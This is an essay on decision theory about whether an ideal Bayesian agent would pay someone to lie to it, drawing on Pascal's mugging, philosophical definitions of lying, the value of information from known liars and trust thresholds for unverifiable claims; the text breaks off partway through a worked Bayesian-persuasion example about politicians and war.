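# Would an ideal agent ever pay someone to lie to it?

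## The claim and the objection to it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. Much of it concerns an ideal agent, an imagined decision-maker that learns from evidence without error and always takes the option with the best expected result. That evidence includes statements from other people, some of whom gain if the agent believes something false. A post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making, proposed the rule that an ideal agent never pays people to lie to it.

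One reader answered with a counterexample. An agent that has built a lie detector and wants to test it needs someone who will lie to it consistently and on demand, and the ordinary way to get such a person is to pay them. The reader also asked what real situation the rule was meant for, a fair question because the post had grown out of an older puzzle.

### The puzzle behind the post

The post replied to *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior*, another forum post about how an agent should treat an offer that may be an attempt to exploit it. Its test case was Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger asks the agent how likely he is to honour any deal he offers. The agent answers one in a quadrillion, so he promises it 100 quadrillion units of money tomorrow in exchange for 20 today. The agent multiplies the promised amount by the probability and gets 100, which is more than 20, so it pays. The mugger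 can repeat the offer until the agent is broke.

Those numbers come from *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay that works through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the problem. The essay describes a general view that a system open to this kind of exploitation is irrational, and the rule about lies rests on a similar intuition.

*Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* allows that the mugger's offer might be an honest chance at a large gain or a swindle, like the letter from a Nigerian prince who needs a small advance fee before he can share his fortune. The post looks for a prior (the probabilities an agent starts from, before the evidence comes in) that would separate the two. When nobody is trying to exploit the agent, this prior should reduce to the universal prior, a theoretical standard that gives simpler hypotheses more weight. It should severely penalise an attack by a less intelligent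 adversary, with a larger penalty for a wider gap in intelligence. But an attack by a vastly more intelligent adversary would look no different from an ordinary offer, so the post concedes that a clever enough mugger would get the money.

A comment under that post suggests letting the probability fall in proportion to the size of the promise, and *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* defends the same linear rule. If the agent gives a promise of X a probability of c/X, the promise has an expected value of c however large X is. With c below 20, the agent keeps its money even if the mugger raises his offer. If the probability fell more slowly, a large enough promise would still persuade the agent to pay. If it fell faster, the agent would be inconsistent, because it might accept a mugging for a penny 2,000 times and refuse the same mugging for $20.

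The linear rule works by removing the reward for telling a bigger lie. The LessWrong post extended this idea from muggers to anyone who tells the agent something.

### Two demands

From its assertion the post drew two demands: nobody should gain by having a lie believed, and nobody should lose by telling the truth.

A car sale shows how strict these two demands are. Suppose a second-hand car is worth £5,000 to a buyer if the gearbox is sound and £3,000 if it is worn, and only the seller knows which. A buyer who takes the seller's word will pay £5,000 on hearing "it's sound", so the owner of a worn car makes £2,000 by lying. The first demand is that lying bring no such profit, and the simplest way to meet it is to offer the same price whatever the seller says. The second demand protects the owner who admits that the gearbox is worn. A buyer who had heard nothing, and thought the gearbox equally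 likely to be sound or worn, would have offered £4,000. If the admission brings the price down to £3,000, the owner gets £1,000 less than by staying silent.

According to the post, if everybody met the second demand, people could tell the truth without fear for themselves, and public knowledge would be as great as possible, although the information might still help or hurt somebody else. The first demand would make lying pointless, since people might believe a lie but would never act on it in a way that benefited the liar. It also has much odder consequences. The buyer who ignores every seller ignores the honest ones too, and so offers £4,000 for a car whose owner truthfully says it is worth £5,000.

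### Two readings of "pay"

The lie-detector objection seems to address a different claim from the post's, which does not involve hiring a liar. The post's author, eva_, replied in *All of eva_'s Comments + Replies* that paying someone to lie to you means creating an incentive for them to deceive you, "not merely giving them money to speak falsehoods". The arrangements to avoid are those in which you need true information from people who can profit at your expense by giving you false information.

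The claim can therefore be read as two different rules. The loose reading forbids giving anyone money to say false things to you, and the strict reading forbids giving anyone a reason to deceive you at your expense. A person can break either rule without breaking the other. The car buyer who believes a false "it's sound" hasn't hired anyone to lie, but breaks the strict rule by paying an extra £2,000 that rewards the lie. The owner of the lie detector who pays a volunteer to say false things breaks the loose rule but apparently not the strict one, because the owner doesn't depend on the volunteer for facts. Another reader rephrased the post's claim as a rule against encouraging other agents to lie by believing their lies, and eva_ accepted this as probably the better phrasing.

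An objector can refute the loose reading with a single test worth its price, because the claim contains the word "never". To refute the strict reading, the objector has to show that the arrangement gives somebody a reason to deceive the agent at its expense, and that an ideal agent would enter it anyway.

The strict reading may save the claim only by making it trivial, since an ideal agent obviously does not arrange to be cheated. But an arrangement can give people a reason to deceive the agent and still leave it better off overall than any arrangement that gives them no such reason, and then an ideal agent will choose it. eva_ thought that such arrangements exist and so rejected the claim, arguing that it makes sense to trust people in some situations even though a trusting strategy can be exploited.

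The rest of the exchange was mostly about terminology. Another commenter offered two more counterexamples, intruders hired to test an organisation's security and surveys that direct some people to answer falsely. eva_ replied that neither is lying, then asked for a word that means deceiving someone antisocially, to their harm and your benefit. Gunnar_Zarncke thought "deceive" would do, since it already implies the antisocial part. But that suggestion conflates several things that must be distinguished in these cases.

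### Ideal agents, lies and deception

In this report, an ideal agent is one that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a text on decision theory, uses a model with the same parts. The agent has degrees of belief that obey the laws of probability and change as information comes in, and a utility function that represents its goals by scoring how good each outcome would be. To get the expected utility of an act, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. For an agent that cares only about money, a bet on a fair coin that wins 6 on heads and loses 4 on tails has an expected utility of 3 minus 2, or 1, so the agent takes the bet.

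Bayes' rule settles how far a statement should move the agent. What counts is how much likelier people are to make the statement when it is true than when it is false. Suppose every owner of a sound car says "it's sound", and so does one in three owners of a worn car. A buyer who began at 50 per cent should then move to

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 0.75,

at which point the car is worth 0.75 × £5,000 + 0.25 × £3,000 = £4,500. If the buyer pays that, the price is right on average. Yet the owner of a worn car who lied leaves with £1,500 more than an admission would have brought. Correct reasoning does not by itself stop an agent from rewarding liars, so the assertion adds something to the definition of an ideal agent and could turn out false.

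A lie is a statement the speaker believes false, made as if it were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) separates what lying is from whether it is wrong, and only the first question matters here. It says the most common definition requires an untruthful statement, meaning one that the speaker believes to be false. An owner who thinks the gearbox is worn and calls it sound has said something untruthful, even if the gearbox later turns out to be fine. Some philosophers also require the statement to be false. An owner who keeps quiet about the gearbox has not lied, because lying requires a statement, although silence can be a lie if the owner and the listener agreed beforehand that it would stand for certain words. The phrase "as if it were true" excludes jokes and lines spoken on a stage.

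Deception means deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, with or without a lie. *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* counts as deception true statements that mislead, actions that convey a false impression, and deliberately withholding information where this leads a person to a false conclusion. The owner who truthfully says "I had a mechanic look at the gearbox last month", and hopes the buyer won't ask what the mechanic found, is deceiving the buyer if the buyer falls for it. A lie can also fail to deceive, as when the buyer has already read the mechanic's report. The definitions of lying and deception don't require the hearer to be worse off, so "deceive" is not quite the word eva_ was looking for.

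The lie-detector case involves a commissioned lie, which is a false statement made at the request of the person who hears it.

### Must a liar intend to deceive?

Whether a commissioned lie is really a lie depends on how lying is defined, which philosophers dispute. On the traditional definition, as Fallis (2015) gives it, you lie if and only if you say something you believe to be false and intend to deceive someone into believing it. Bald-faced lies are a problem for this definition because they fool nobody and are not meant to. In a well-known example from the philosopher Thomas Carson, a student who has openly bragged about cheating denies it to the dean. The student knows that the dean, who fears a lawsuit, will not punish anyone who does not confess. The dean will not believe the denial and the student does not need him to, yet most people would say that the student lied.

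Many philosophers have responded by dropping the intention to deceive from the definition of lying. Krstić (2021) lists Thomas Aquinas, Carson and Fallis among them. On their view, asserting what you believe to be false is enough to count as lying. Jennifer Lackey calls this "an unhappy divorce", because separating lying from deception removes the obvious explanation of why lying seems wrong. She holds that all lies are deceptive in some sense of the word. Fallis replies that bald-faced lies are not deceptive on any plausible account.

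Harris defends the link differently in *Intentionalism and bald-faced lies*, keeping the older idea that to assert something is to intend your listener to believe it, and treating some bald-faced lies as irrational attempts to deceive. A milder position is that the standard definition picks out the kind of lie philosophers mostly care about, even if it does not cover every lie. *Lying and Deception* raises this as a possible reply, but argues that the definition is inadequate even for lies that are meant to deceive.

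If you pay a friend to tell you that Paris is the capital of Spain, you both know that the statement is false, and each of you knows that the other knows. In this respect the case is like the standard bald-faced lie, in which, as Krstić explains, the liar believes that the falsehood is common knowledge. On the traditional definition, which requires an intention to deceive, your friend has not lied. You have therefore not paid for a lie, and this version of the objection fails because of how "lie" is defined. If lying doesn't require an intention to deceive, your friend may well have lied. Even then, she may not have asserted anything, since reciting a sentence on request is close to acting.

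The result is different if you pay your friend to make ten statements about her childhood, some true and some false, and to try to get you to believe all ten. You know that some will be lies, but not which ones. If she falsely says that she grew up with a pet goat, she intends you to believe it, and you may. She has then lied by both the traditional definition and the newer one, and she did it because you paid her.

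Someone who wants to test a lie detector could make either request, so the traditional definition cannot be used to defend the loose reading. The strict reading is easier to defend because it depends on what you lose if your friend succeeds. You probably lose nothing by believing in the goat for an afternoon.

For the other cases, it is therefore more useful to ask three questions than to argue over the word "lie", since that argument will not settle them. The first is what the money buys, which may be a false statement for its own sake or something that the false statement makes possible, such as a measurement. The second is who, if anyone, ends up with a false belief. The third is whether the payer gains, in expected utility, compared with keeping the money. The man who answers the Nigerian prince pays for a share in a fortune, ends up with the false belief himself, and loses his fee.

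## A report bought from a known liar

An agent gains by paying for a false statement only if the statement is worth more to it than the price. Decision theorists measure that worth as the value of information, which is the expected utility of deciding after a signal minus that of deciding without it. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that this value is never negative when the signal is free. Skyrms goes through the proof in *The Value of Knowledge* and reports that the philosopher Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of it in two manuscript pages in the 1920s. The proof doesn't require the signal to be true, so it also covers a liar's statements.

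### Why free information cannot hurt

Suppose an agent must choose one act from a list and can first observe a signal at no cost. Write P(e) for the probability of signal e, and U(a | e) for the expected utility of act a once the agent has seen e. An agent that doesn't look has to settle on a single act for every signal, so the best it can expect is

max over a of [ Σ P(e) × U(a | e) ].

An agent that looks can pick a different act after each signal, so it expects

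Σ P(e) × [ max over a of U(a | e) ].

Let a* be the best act for the agent that doesn't look. The agent that looks can still choose a* whatever it sees, so after each signal its best act is at least as good as a*. This holds for every signal, so it holds on average, which proves the theorem. Looking is strictly better if there is some chance of a signal that would make another act better than a*.

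Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that wants to maximise total income can impose one tax regime on the whole United States, or give each state the regime that works best there. The state-by-state policy can't do worse, because the government can still give every state the same regime. The statistician Leonard Savage had made the same point when he wrote that "the person is free to ignore the observation", a line Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*.

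The proof assumes that looking at something doesn't change it. Skyrms's example of a violation is a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. The proof also assumes the agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. The guarantee holds only on average, since any particular signal can mislead.

### What a liar's report is worth

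Take an agent that can buy a machine. The machine is sound with probability 0.7, and buying it gains 100 if it is sound and loses 200 if it is faulty. Buying blind has an expected utility of

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10,

which beats the 0 from walking away, so the agent buys. If it could find out the truth first, it would buy only sound machines and expect 0.7 × 100 = 70. Perfect information therefore adds 60.

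Suppose a reporter inspects the machine and says "sound" or "faulty", and her reliability is 0.9, meaning that she tells the truth nine times in ten whatever the machine's condition. The probability that the machine is sound and she calls it sound is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the probability that it is faulty and she calls it sound is 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. An agent that buys only when she says "sound" therefore has an expected utility of 0.63 × 100 − 0.03 × 200 = 57. Buying when she says "faulty" as well would change this by 0.07 × 100 − 0.27 × 200 = −47, so the agent does not buy in that case. Her report raises the agent's expected utility from 10 to 57.

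A reporter of reliability 0.1 lies nine times in ten. Whether the item is sound or faulty, she is as likely to call it "faulty" as the first reporter is to call it "sound", so the agent buys when she says "faulty" and again expects 57.

| Reliability | The agent buys if she says | Expected utility | Value of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "sound" | 70 | 60 |
| 0.9 | "sound" | 57 | 47 |
| 0.5 | either | 10 | 0 |
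| 0.1 | "faulty" | 57 | 47 |
| 0 | "faulty" | 70 | 60 |

The constant liar in the bottom row is worth exactly as much as the perfect truth-teller, because the agent can predict her falsehoods. A report loses its value when the agent can't predict whether it is true. The reporter in the middle, whose statements are true half the time, is therefore worthless. So is every other reporter here with a reliability between about 0.46 and 0.54, because her report changes the agent's belief too little to change what it does.

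Reliability has to mean the chance that a report is true in each possible state of the facts, not just how often the reporter is right overall. If 70 per cent of machines are sound, a reporter who calls every machine sound is right 70 per cent of the time, but the reports are worth nothing. Oey and Vul note in *Inferring truth from lies* (2022) that a liar who always says the same thing teaches the listener as little as one who speaks at random.

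Ahmed and Salow give a similar result for a racing tipster. A punter can make an even-money bet on a horse called Red Rum. The punter thinks the horse has probability x of winning if the tipster forecasts a win, and y if the tipster forecasts a loss. It is rational to listen to a free tip whatever x and y are. If x is low and y is high, the punter should back the horse when the tipster says it will lose.

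The machine buyer is better off buying the constant liar's report at any fee below 60. If the truth-teller charges 30 and the liar charges 20, an ideal agent hires the liar. It then pays for a report it is certain will be false, which the loose reading rules out, but it gains 40 and nobody ends up with a false belief.

The agent is paying for information and would just as happily have paid for the truth, but the loose reading bans the payment whatever the motive. A better objection is that if both parties know she says "faulty" about all and only the sound machines, then "faulty" has become a code word for "sound" and she isn't lying. Whether that's right depends on her intention. She is speaking in code if she knows the agent will reverse her words and is content with that. But if she hopes the agent will take her at her word, she is lying by any of the definitions philosophers have offered,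 and the agent still profits from the lie.

Reversing a liar's statement reveals the truth here because there are only two possible answers. Suppose instead that the agent knows exactly one of ten parts is broken and asks which. A liar who names a wrong part at random rules out only that part, leaving nine. But if the liar always lies, the agent can find the broken part with four yes-or-no questions, such as "Is it one of the first five?"

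### A reporter who is either honest or a liar

So far the agent has known the reporter's habits. Suppose now that she is either a constant truth-teller or a constant liar, and the agent thinks the two equally likely. She says "sound" if she is honest and the machine is sound, or if she is a liar and the machine is faulty:

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5.

The first of these terms is 0.35, so the probability that the machine is sound, given that she says so, is 0.35 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7, the same as before she spoke. It also stays at 0.7 if she says "faulty", so the report is worth nothing. But hearing "sound" should raise the agent's probability that she is honest from 0.5 to 0.7, because the machine was more likely to be sound than faulty.

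The agent can test her with one question whose answer it already knows. If she says that two and two make five, she is the liar, and the agent can reverse whatever she says about the machine. Her report is now worth 60. The report is useless alone, and so is the arithmetic question, since it has nothing to do with machines, but an agent should pay up to 60 for the two together, in either order.

The arithmetic check works only on a liar with a fixed habit. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 0.9 chance that the reporter always tells the truth and a 0.1 chance that she always lies. Her report alone is worth 47, the same as a report from someone who lies at random one time in ten. Asking her the arithmetic question first raises the value of her report to 60. It adds nothing to the random liar's report, because one of his answers doesn't help predict whether the next will be true. The check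 would also fail against a reporter who is honest about arithmetic but lies about machines.

### How people learn from liars

Oey and Vul tested whether people can recover the truth from a false report when they know what the liar wants. They had 131 undergraduates play a game against a computer, without telling them whether their opponent was a computer or a person. In each round, a sender drew 100 red and blue marbles from a virtual jar and sent the judge a picture of the draw, which the sender could doctor by clicking on marbles to change their colour. The judge then estimated how many marbles had really been red, and lost a point for each marble of error. The sender scored by making the judge overestimate in one version of the game and underestimate in the other.

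Participants had to click more to tell a bigger lie. In one condition, each change took one click. In the other, the first change took one click, the second took two, and so on, so changing four marbles took ten clicks. Participants alternated between the two roles for 100 rounds.

As judges, participants corrected the reports in the right direction. On average, they guessed about 7 marbles below the reported number when the sender wanted a high guess and about 6 above it when the sender wanted a low one. They also corrected by about 4 marbles more when lying was cheap. The computer's lies averaged 5 marbles in every condition, and participants got no feedback on individual rounds, so this 4-marble difference must have come from what they assumed about the sender. They seem to have based those assumptions on themselves. People who told bigger lies as senders made bigger corrections as judges,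 and this relationship accounted for 32 per cent of the variation that the conditions didn't explain.

The design of the game also lets you calculate how useful the liar's reports were. A judge who ignored the report and guessed 50 every time would have been wrong by about 16 marbles on average. One who believed the report would have been wrong by 5, and one who knew the computer's policy and subtracted 5 from each inflated report would have been wrong by less than 2. Even an unsuspecting judge would have done better with the report than without it, because the lies stayed close to the truth.

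I expect people to do worse outside the laboratory, where a liar doesn't announce whether he is overstating or understating. Oey and Vul acknowledge that, unlike most liars, their senders had no reason to look honest, and that many lies have no obvious size. If someone who earns $100,000 reports $1,000,000, the listener could measure the lie as $900,000 or as one extra zero.

### Wanting the false belief itself

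An agent might want a lie for a different reason. Suppose it already owns the machine, can't repair or sell it, and only wants to believe that the machine is sound. It pays the reporter to say "sound" no matter what she finds.

This doesn't work if the agent remembers the arrangement. She was certain to say "sound" either way, so the word is no evidence, and the agent's belief stays at 0.7. More elaborate instructions run into a general fact about Bayes' rule. Averaging the agent's possible later beliefs that the machine is sound, each weighted by its probability, gives

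Σ P(e) × P(sound | e) = Σ P(sound and e) = P(sound).

The agent's expected posterior equals its prior. If the reporter's reliability is 0.9, for instance, the agent has a 0.66 chance of hearing "sound", which raises its confidence to about 0.95, and a 0.34 chance of hearing "faulty", which lowers it to about 0.21. The weighted average is still 0.7. Any instruction that might make the agent more confident might also make it less confident, and the expected changes cancel exactly.

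The agent can still choose how to spread the risk, so in some cases it would pay for lies. Suppose its peace of mind is worth 10 if its confidence reaches 0.8 and nothing otherwise. With an honest reporter, it gets peace of mind 70 per cent of the time, for an expected value of 7. Suppose it instead tells her to be honest about sound machines but to call half of the faulty ones sound. She will say "sound" with probability 0.7 + 0.15 = 0.85, and the agent's confidence on hearing it will be 0.7 ÷ 0.85, or about 0.82. This is above 0.8, so the expected value rises to 8.5. This agent reasons perfectly, and it would pay up to 1.5 more for a reporter who sometimes lies to it than for an honest one.

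That case depends on comfort arriving all at once when confidence reaches a threshold. If comfort grew in proportion to confidence, every instruction would yield the same expected value, 7. Even with a threshold, the agent buys only a chance of a false belief, because when a machine is faulty, it still hears the bad news half the time.

To be sure of the comforting belief, the agent has to forget the order or reason badly about what it hears. It could tell the reporter to say "sound" regardless, then take a drug that erases the memory and leaves it thinking she is 0.9 reliable. Its confidence that the machine is sound will then go to 0.95 whether or not it is. Skyrms's condition M rules out such plans. It requires your current probability for a claim, conditional on your later giving the claim a certain probability, to equal that later probability. The condition holds automatically if your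 probabilities will change only through learning by Bayes' rule. Ulysses violates it because he expects the sirens' song to persuade him that the rocks are harmless, yet expects them to remain dangerous. He therefore arranges not to act on what he will believe.

Skyrms adds that anyone who violates condition M can lose money for certain. On the day of the order, our agent would sell for 0.70 a ticket that pays 1 if the machine is sound. The next day, drugged and reassured, it would buy the ticket back for 0.95, losing 0.25 whether or not the machine worked.

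The false belief can cost more if the agent still has a decision to make. Suppose it hasn't bought the machine yet, and the machine has only a 0.6 probability of being sound. Buying then has an expected value of 60 − 80 = −20, so a clear-headed agent doesn't buy it, while the drugged one does and loses 20 on average. Taking the drug might still be the best choice for an agent that values comfort enough. But it stops being an ideal agent when it takes the drug, because forgetting doesn't follow Bayes' rule.

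### When an agent would rather not know

Good's theorem has exceptions in which the truth can hurt an agent, and these might seem to give it a reason to pay for lies. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, list the main conditions under which the theorem holds and how it fails without them. In most of these failures, the agent is no longer free to ignore what it has learned.

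Cases where an agent would pay to avoid the truth probably don't support buying lies, because a constant liar passes on exactly as much information as a truth-teller. The agent should therefore pay to avoid her as well. It can safely listen only to a reporter whose statements carry no information, such as one who answers by tossing a coin, and she is no better than silence. The agent might still hire her if it would otherwise have to hear the truth, for example if she is a colleague who can't keep a secret but would agree to talk nonsense. It would then be paying to stay ignorant, though some of the statements it heard would be false.

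In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in an opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that you would also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theorists judge an act by how good it would be to learn that you had done it, so they take only the opaque box. Skyrms asks what they should do if they can peek into it first. Whatever they see, they will then take both boxes, because only the extra $1,000 is still at stake. If the predictor is right nine times in ten, including about people who peek, the expected value is $101,000 if they peek and $900,000 if they don't, so they should pay a great deal to keep the box shut.

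Causal decision theorists, who judge an act by what it brings about, have no reason to pay a known liar to keep them ignorant. If she always says "empty" when the box is full and "full" when it is empty, they learn as much from her report as from opening the box. Skyrms shows that Good's theorem still holds for them, so they never expect to do worse by getting free information before they choose.

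**Imprecise probabilities.** Some philosophers think that an agent with very little evidence should use a set of probabilities rather than a single one. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, describe ten black and ten white marbles, divided in unknown proportions between two urns of ten. A coin toss picks an urn, someone draws a marble from it, and you can take a bet that wins 3 on black and loses 1 on white. The chance of black is 0.5 overall, so the bet is worth 1. But if you learn which urn the coin picked, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because you don't know what that urn contains, and the bet's expected value could be anything from −1 to 3. An agent that judges each option by its lowest possible expected value will then refuse the bet and get nothing, so it would pay up to 1 to avoid learning which urn it was.

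Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, also argue that an agent with a set of probabilities is sometimes better off ignoring information. Bradley and Steele defend a more permissive rule that sometimes allows such an agent to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires it. On either view, a liar who always names the wrong urn harms the agent as much as someone who names the right one. An ideal agent with a single probability for each claim never has this problem.

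**Merely finitely additive beliefs.** Probabilities normally add up even over an infinite list of possibilities. If they need to add up only over finite lists, an agent can believe that someone picked a positive whole number in a way that gave every number probability zero. Suppose a fair coin decides how to pick a number. On heads, someone picks it in this way. On tails, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. The agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for heads. Whatever number it then learns had some chance of coming up on tails and none on heads, so the agent becomes certain of tails.

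Here the expected posterior does not equal the prior, so the argument that nobody can buy a belief fails. An agent that wanted to be sure of tails could pay to hear the number, but it would be buying a true report, so it would not need a liar. An agent with a good bet on heads would pay not to hear the number. Skyrms assumes that probabilities also add up over infinite lists, and notes that without this assumption a bookmaker can guarantee the agent a loss with infinitely many bets that the agent finds acceptable.

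**Inexact observation.** Ahmed and Salow add a case in which the agent can't tell exactly what it has seen. A clock has one hand, sixty positions and no markings, and the agent can judge the hand's position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the agent can tell only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those are even, so the agent concludes that the position is probably even. Wherever the hand is, looking makes the wrong answer seem more likely. If bets on odd and on even each cost 60 cents and pay $1, the agent does best not to look, because after looking it will always buy the losing bet.

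Now suppose a friend looks instead and gives her opinion, which is always wrong. The agent can make 40 cents by betting against her. If it pays her to lie by saying the opposite of what she thinks, everything she says will be true, and the agent can make the same 40 cents by betting on what she says.

**Other players who react.** Wheeler describes a game from the economist Martin Osborne in which knowledge hurts the person who has it. The first player can be cautious and get 1 for certain, or trust the second player and get 2 if she plays safe and 0 if she gambles. If he trusts her, she gets 2 for playing safe, 3 for the gamble that matches the state of the world and 0 for the other gamble. If she doesn't know the state, a gamble gets her only 1.5 on average, so she plays safe, he trusts her, and each gets 2. If she knows the state, she will always pick the right gamble. He foresees this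 and is cautious, so she gets at most 1.5.

She does worse because the first player knows she is informed. If she could learn the state in secret, she would get 3. She therefore has a reason to stay ignorant and let him know it. An informant known always to lie would not help, because the first player would know she could reverse the informant's reports. She could openly pay the informant to answer by coin toss, but dismissing the informant would work just as well if the first player believed it had happened.

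The reporter may also react to how the agent uses her reports. Suppose the constant liar wants the agent to buy faulty machines, and finds out that it buys whenever she says "faulty". She will start telling the truth about the faulty ones, and the agent will buy them. The agent can count on its 60 only while her policy stays fixed.

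## A stranger's claim that cannot be checked

A known liar's report is useful because the agent knows how to interpret it, which it doesn't when a stranger has something to sell. Suppose the stranger owns the machine the agent wants, says it is sound, and won't let anyone look inside. If the agent believes him and he is telling the truth, it gains 100. If it believes him and he is lying, it loses 200 and he keeps the money. The strict reading, which forbids giving anyone a reason to deceive you at your expense, is best suited to cases like this.

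### What total refusal costs

An agent that can't check any claim can be sure of never rewarding a lie only if it never acts on what anyone tells it. In a post, eva_ says this goes too far and compares it to authorities executing everyone so that a murderer who won't confess can't escape execution by keeping quiet.

The same waste occurs on a smaller scale with used cars. A buyer who ignores what sellers say offers £4,000 for every car, whether it is worth £5,000 or £3,000 to him. If the owner of a sound car won't take less than £4,500, he keeps it. That leaves only worn cars, so the buyer cuts his offer to £3,000, and the result is what economists call a market for lemons. Sellers can't profit by lying to this buyer, but each sound car left unsold wastes £500 that he and the owner could have shared.

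eva_ rejected the assertion because of this kind of waste. eva_ instead suggests choosing the level of resistance to exploitation that minimises the total utility the agent expects to lose, including both what liars take and what the agent gives up by turning honest people away.

### The trust threshold

Write p for the probability that the stranger is telling the truth, G for what the agent gains by believing a true claim, and L for what it loses by believing a false one. Refusing him is worth 0, and believing him is worth

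pG − (1 − p)L.

The agent should believe him when this is at least 0, which means when

p ≥ L ÷ (G + L).

With G = 100 and L = 200, the threshold is 2/3. An agent that is 70 per cent sure that the stranger is honest buys the machine and expects to gain 70 − 60 = 10, although it knows that three in ten such sellers cheat.

Now suppose the agent meets many sellers and can judge accurately how likely each one is to be honest. These probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so it meets as many sellers at 10 per cent as at 90. If it believes every seller whose probability is at least t, then on average it earns

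∫ₜ¹ [100p − 200(1 − p)] dp = 50(1 − t²) − 100(1 − t)²

per encounter. The first term on the right is what it gains from honest sellers, and the second is what it loses to liars.

| The agent believes sellers whose p is at least | Gained from honest sellers | Lost to liars | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone) | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| 1/2 | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 |
| 2/3 | 27.8 | 11.1 | 16.7 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 1 | 8.5 |
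| 1 (nobody) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best threshold is 2/3. The agent then believes a third of the sellers it meets, and one in six of those is lying. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would cut its losses to liars from 11.1 to 1, but would cost it 18.3 in honest trade.

The ideal agent in this example knowingly rewards some lies. It ends up paying for false beliefs, and the liars have a reason to keep lying. Yet it is better off than an agent that gives nobody a reason to lie to it, so the strict reading is false if the sellers' honesty is fixed. The agent pays to get access to the honest sellers, and it also has to pay the liars who seem equally honest because it can't tell which are which.

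eva_ adds that other people can't help you choose the threshold, except with arguments you can verify yourself, because they gain if you become more trusting. In the example, a smooth talker who persuades the agent to lower its threshold from 2/3 to 1/3 raises the liars' takings from 11.1 to 44.4 per encounter and reduces the agent's profit to nothing.

A liar can also lower the threshold, L ÷ (G + L), by promising a larger gain G. Pascal's mugger wins this way. The linear rule suggested under *Desiderata for an Adversarial Prior* stops him by making p, the probability that the claim is true, fall as fast as G rises. The threshold formula is safe only if the agent recalculates p for each promise.

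### Estimating a stranger's honesty

Estimating p is most of the difficulty. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* models how a listener should estimate it when someone recommends an action. In this model, the speaker chooses what to say by giving weight λ to the listener's reward and 1 − λ to his own. The listener works backwards from the recommendation, using what she knows about the speaker's reward and his benevolence.

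A simpler version shows the effect. Suppose half of all machines are sound. A salesman without a commission recommends only the sound ones. If he earns a commission, a selfish salesman recommends every machine, while a benevolent one still recommends only the sound ones. If the chance that he is benevolent is h, a machine that he recommends on commission is sound with probability

0.5 ÷ [0.5 + 0.5(1 − h)] = 1 ÷ (2 − h).

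This reaches the threshold of 2/3 when h is 1/2, so the agent should buy on his word only if he is at least as likely to be benevolent as selfish. The commission matters because it could also explain the recommendation.

The researchers tested their model on 626 people in the United States in one experiment and 555 in another. In one scenario, a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommends a credit card and stands to receive a referral bonus of nothing, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants' trust in the recommendation fell as the bonus grew, but it fell less if they thought the speaker cared about them. In the first experiment, the correlation between the model's predictions and the average answers was between 0.94 and 0.99 in each of three scenarios. This is weaker evidence for the model than it would otherwise be, because the researchers had tuned three of its parameters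 to the participants' answers. Cases in which speaker and listener shared the payoff provided a better test. A larger incentive made people more trusting in those cases, as the model predicts, so they weren't simply distrusting anyone with money at stake.

### When a stricter threshold pays

The population example treats the number of liars as fixed. A defender of the strict reading can reply that people lie because it works, so an agent that trusts less will meet fewer liars.

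Suppose each lie requires a forged service record that costs the seller 20, while honest sellers already have a real one. A liar can't tell beforehand how honest he will seem. The share of liars who get past a threshold t is (1 − t)², which is one in nine at 2/3. Lying then brings in 200 ÷ 9 = 22.2 on average, which is more than the forgery costs. If the agent raises its threshold to 0.69, lying brings in only 19.2, so the liars stop coming. The agent then loses nothing to liars and gains 26.2 from honest sellers, compared with the 16.7 it earned before.

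This agent profits by obeying the strict rule, because the cost of forgery leaves no seller with a reason to lie to it. But if a forged record cost only 2, the agent would have to raise its threshold above 0.9 to deter the liars, and would earn less than 9.5. It would do better to keep the threshold at 2/3 and tolerate them. The break-even forgery cost is about 6.7. Below that, the agent loses more from forgone honest trade than it saves by deterring every liar. Above about 22.2, the ordinary threshold already deters them all.

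Deterrence also requires would-be liars to know the agent's policy before they decide whether to lie. A stranger who knows nothing about the agent decides without knowing its policy, so being strict with him deters nobody. Even a well-known policy may be hard to keep. Once the liars have gone, every seller who turns up is honest, and the agent gains 100 by believing one its policy requires it to refuse. If sellers expect it to give in, the liars will return, so the agent needs some way to commit to its policy in advance.

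### Adding a lie detector

*Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection* (Min and Ederer, 2025) shows that a lie detector that catches some lies may not help the agent, because the other side can respond by lying more.

Their model has a sender, who learns which of two states the world is in, and a receiver, who doesn't. The sender wants the receiver to take a certain action in either state. The receiver wants to take it in only one, and initially thinks that state too unlikely to act. Before learning the state, the sender commits to how often it will lie in each one, and the receiver knows these rates. A message is a lie if it doesn't match the state. The detector flags each lie with probability q and never flags a truth, and both sides know q. The sender cares about being caught only because it can affect what the receiver does.

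In their example, politicians always want war, while voters want it only when war is good. Take the values that Min and Ederer use in their graphs, a one-in-three chance that war is good and voters who support it if they think the chance is at least one half. Without a detector, the politicians say "war is good" whenever it is, and also half the time when it is bad. Voters who hear "war is good" then put the chance at

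(1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 1/2,

which is just enough to win their support. The voters make the right decision two times in three, as often as if they had ignored the politicians and always voted for peace.

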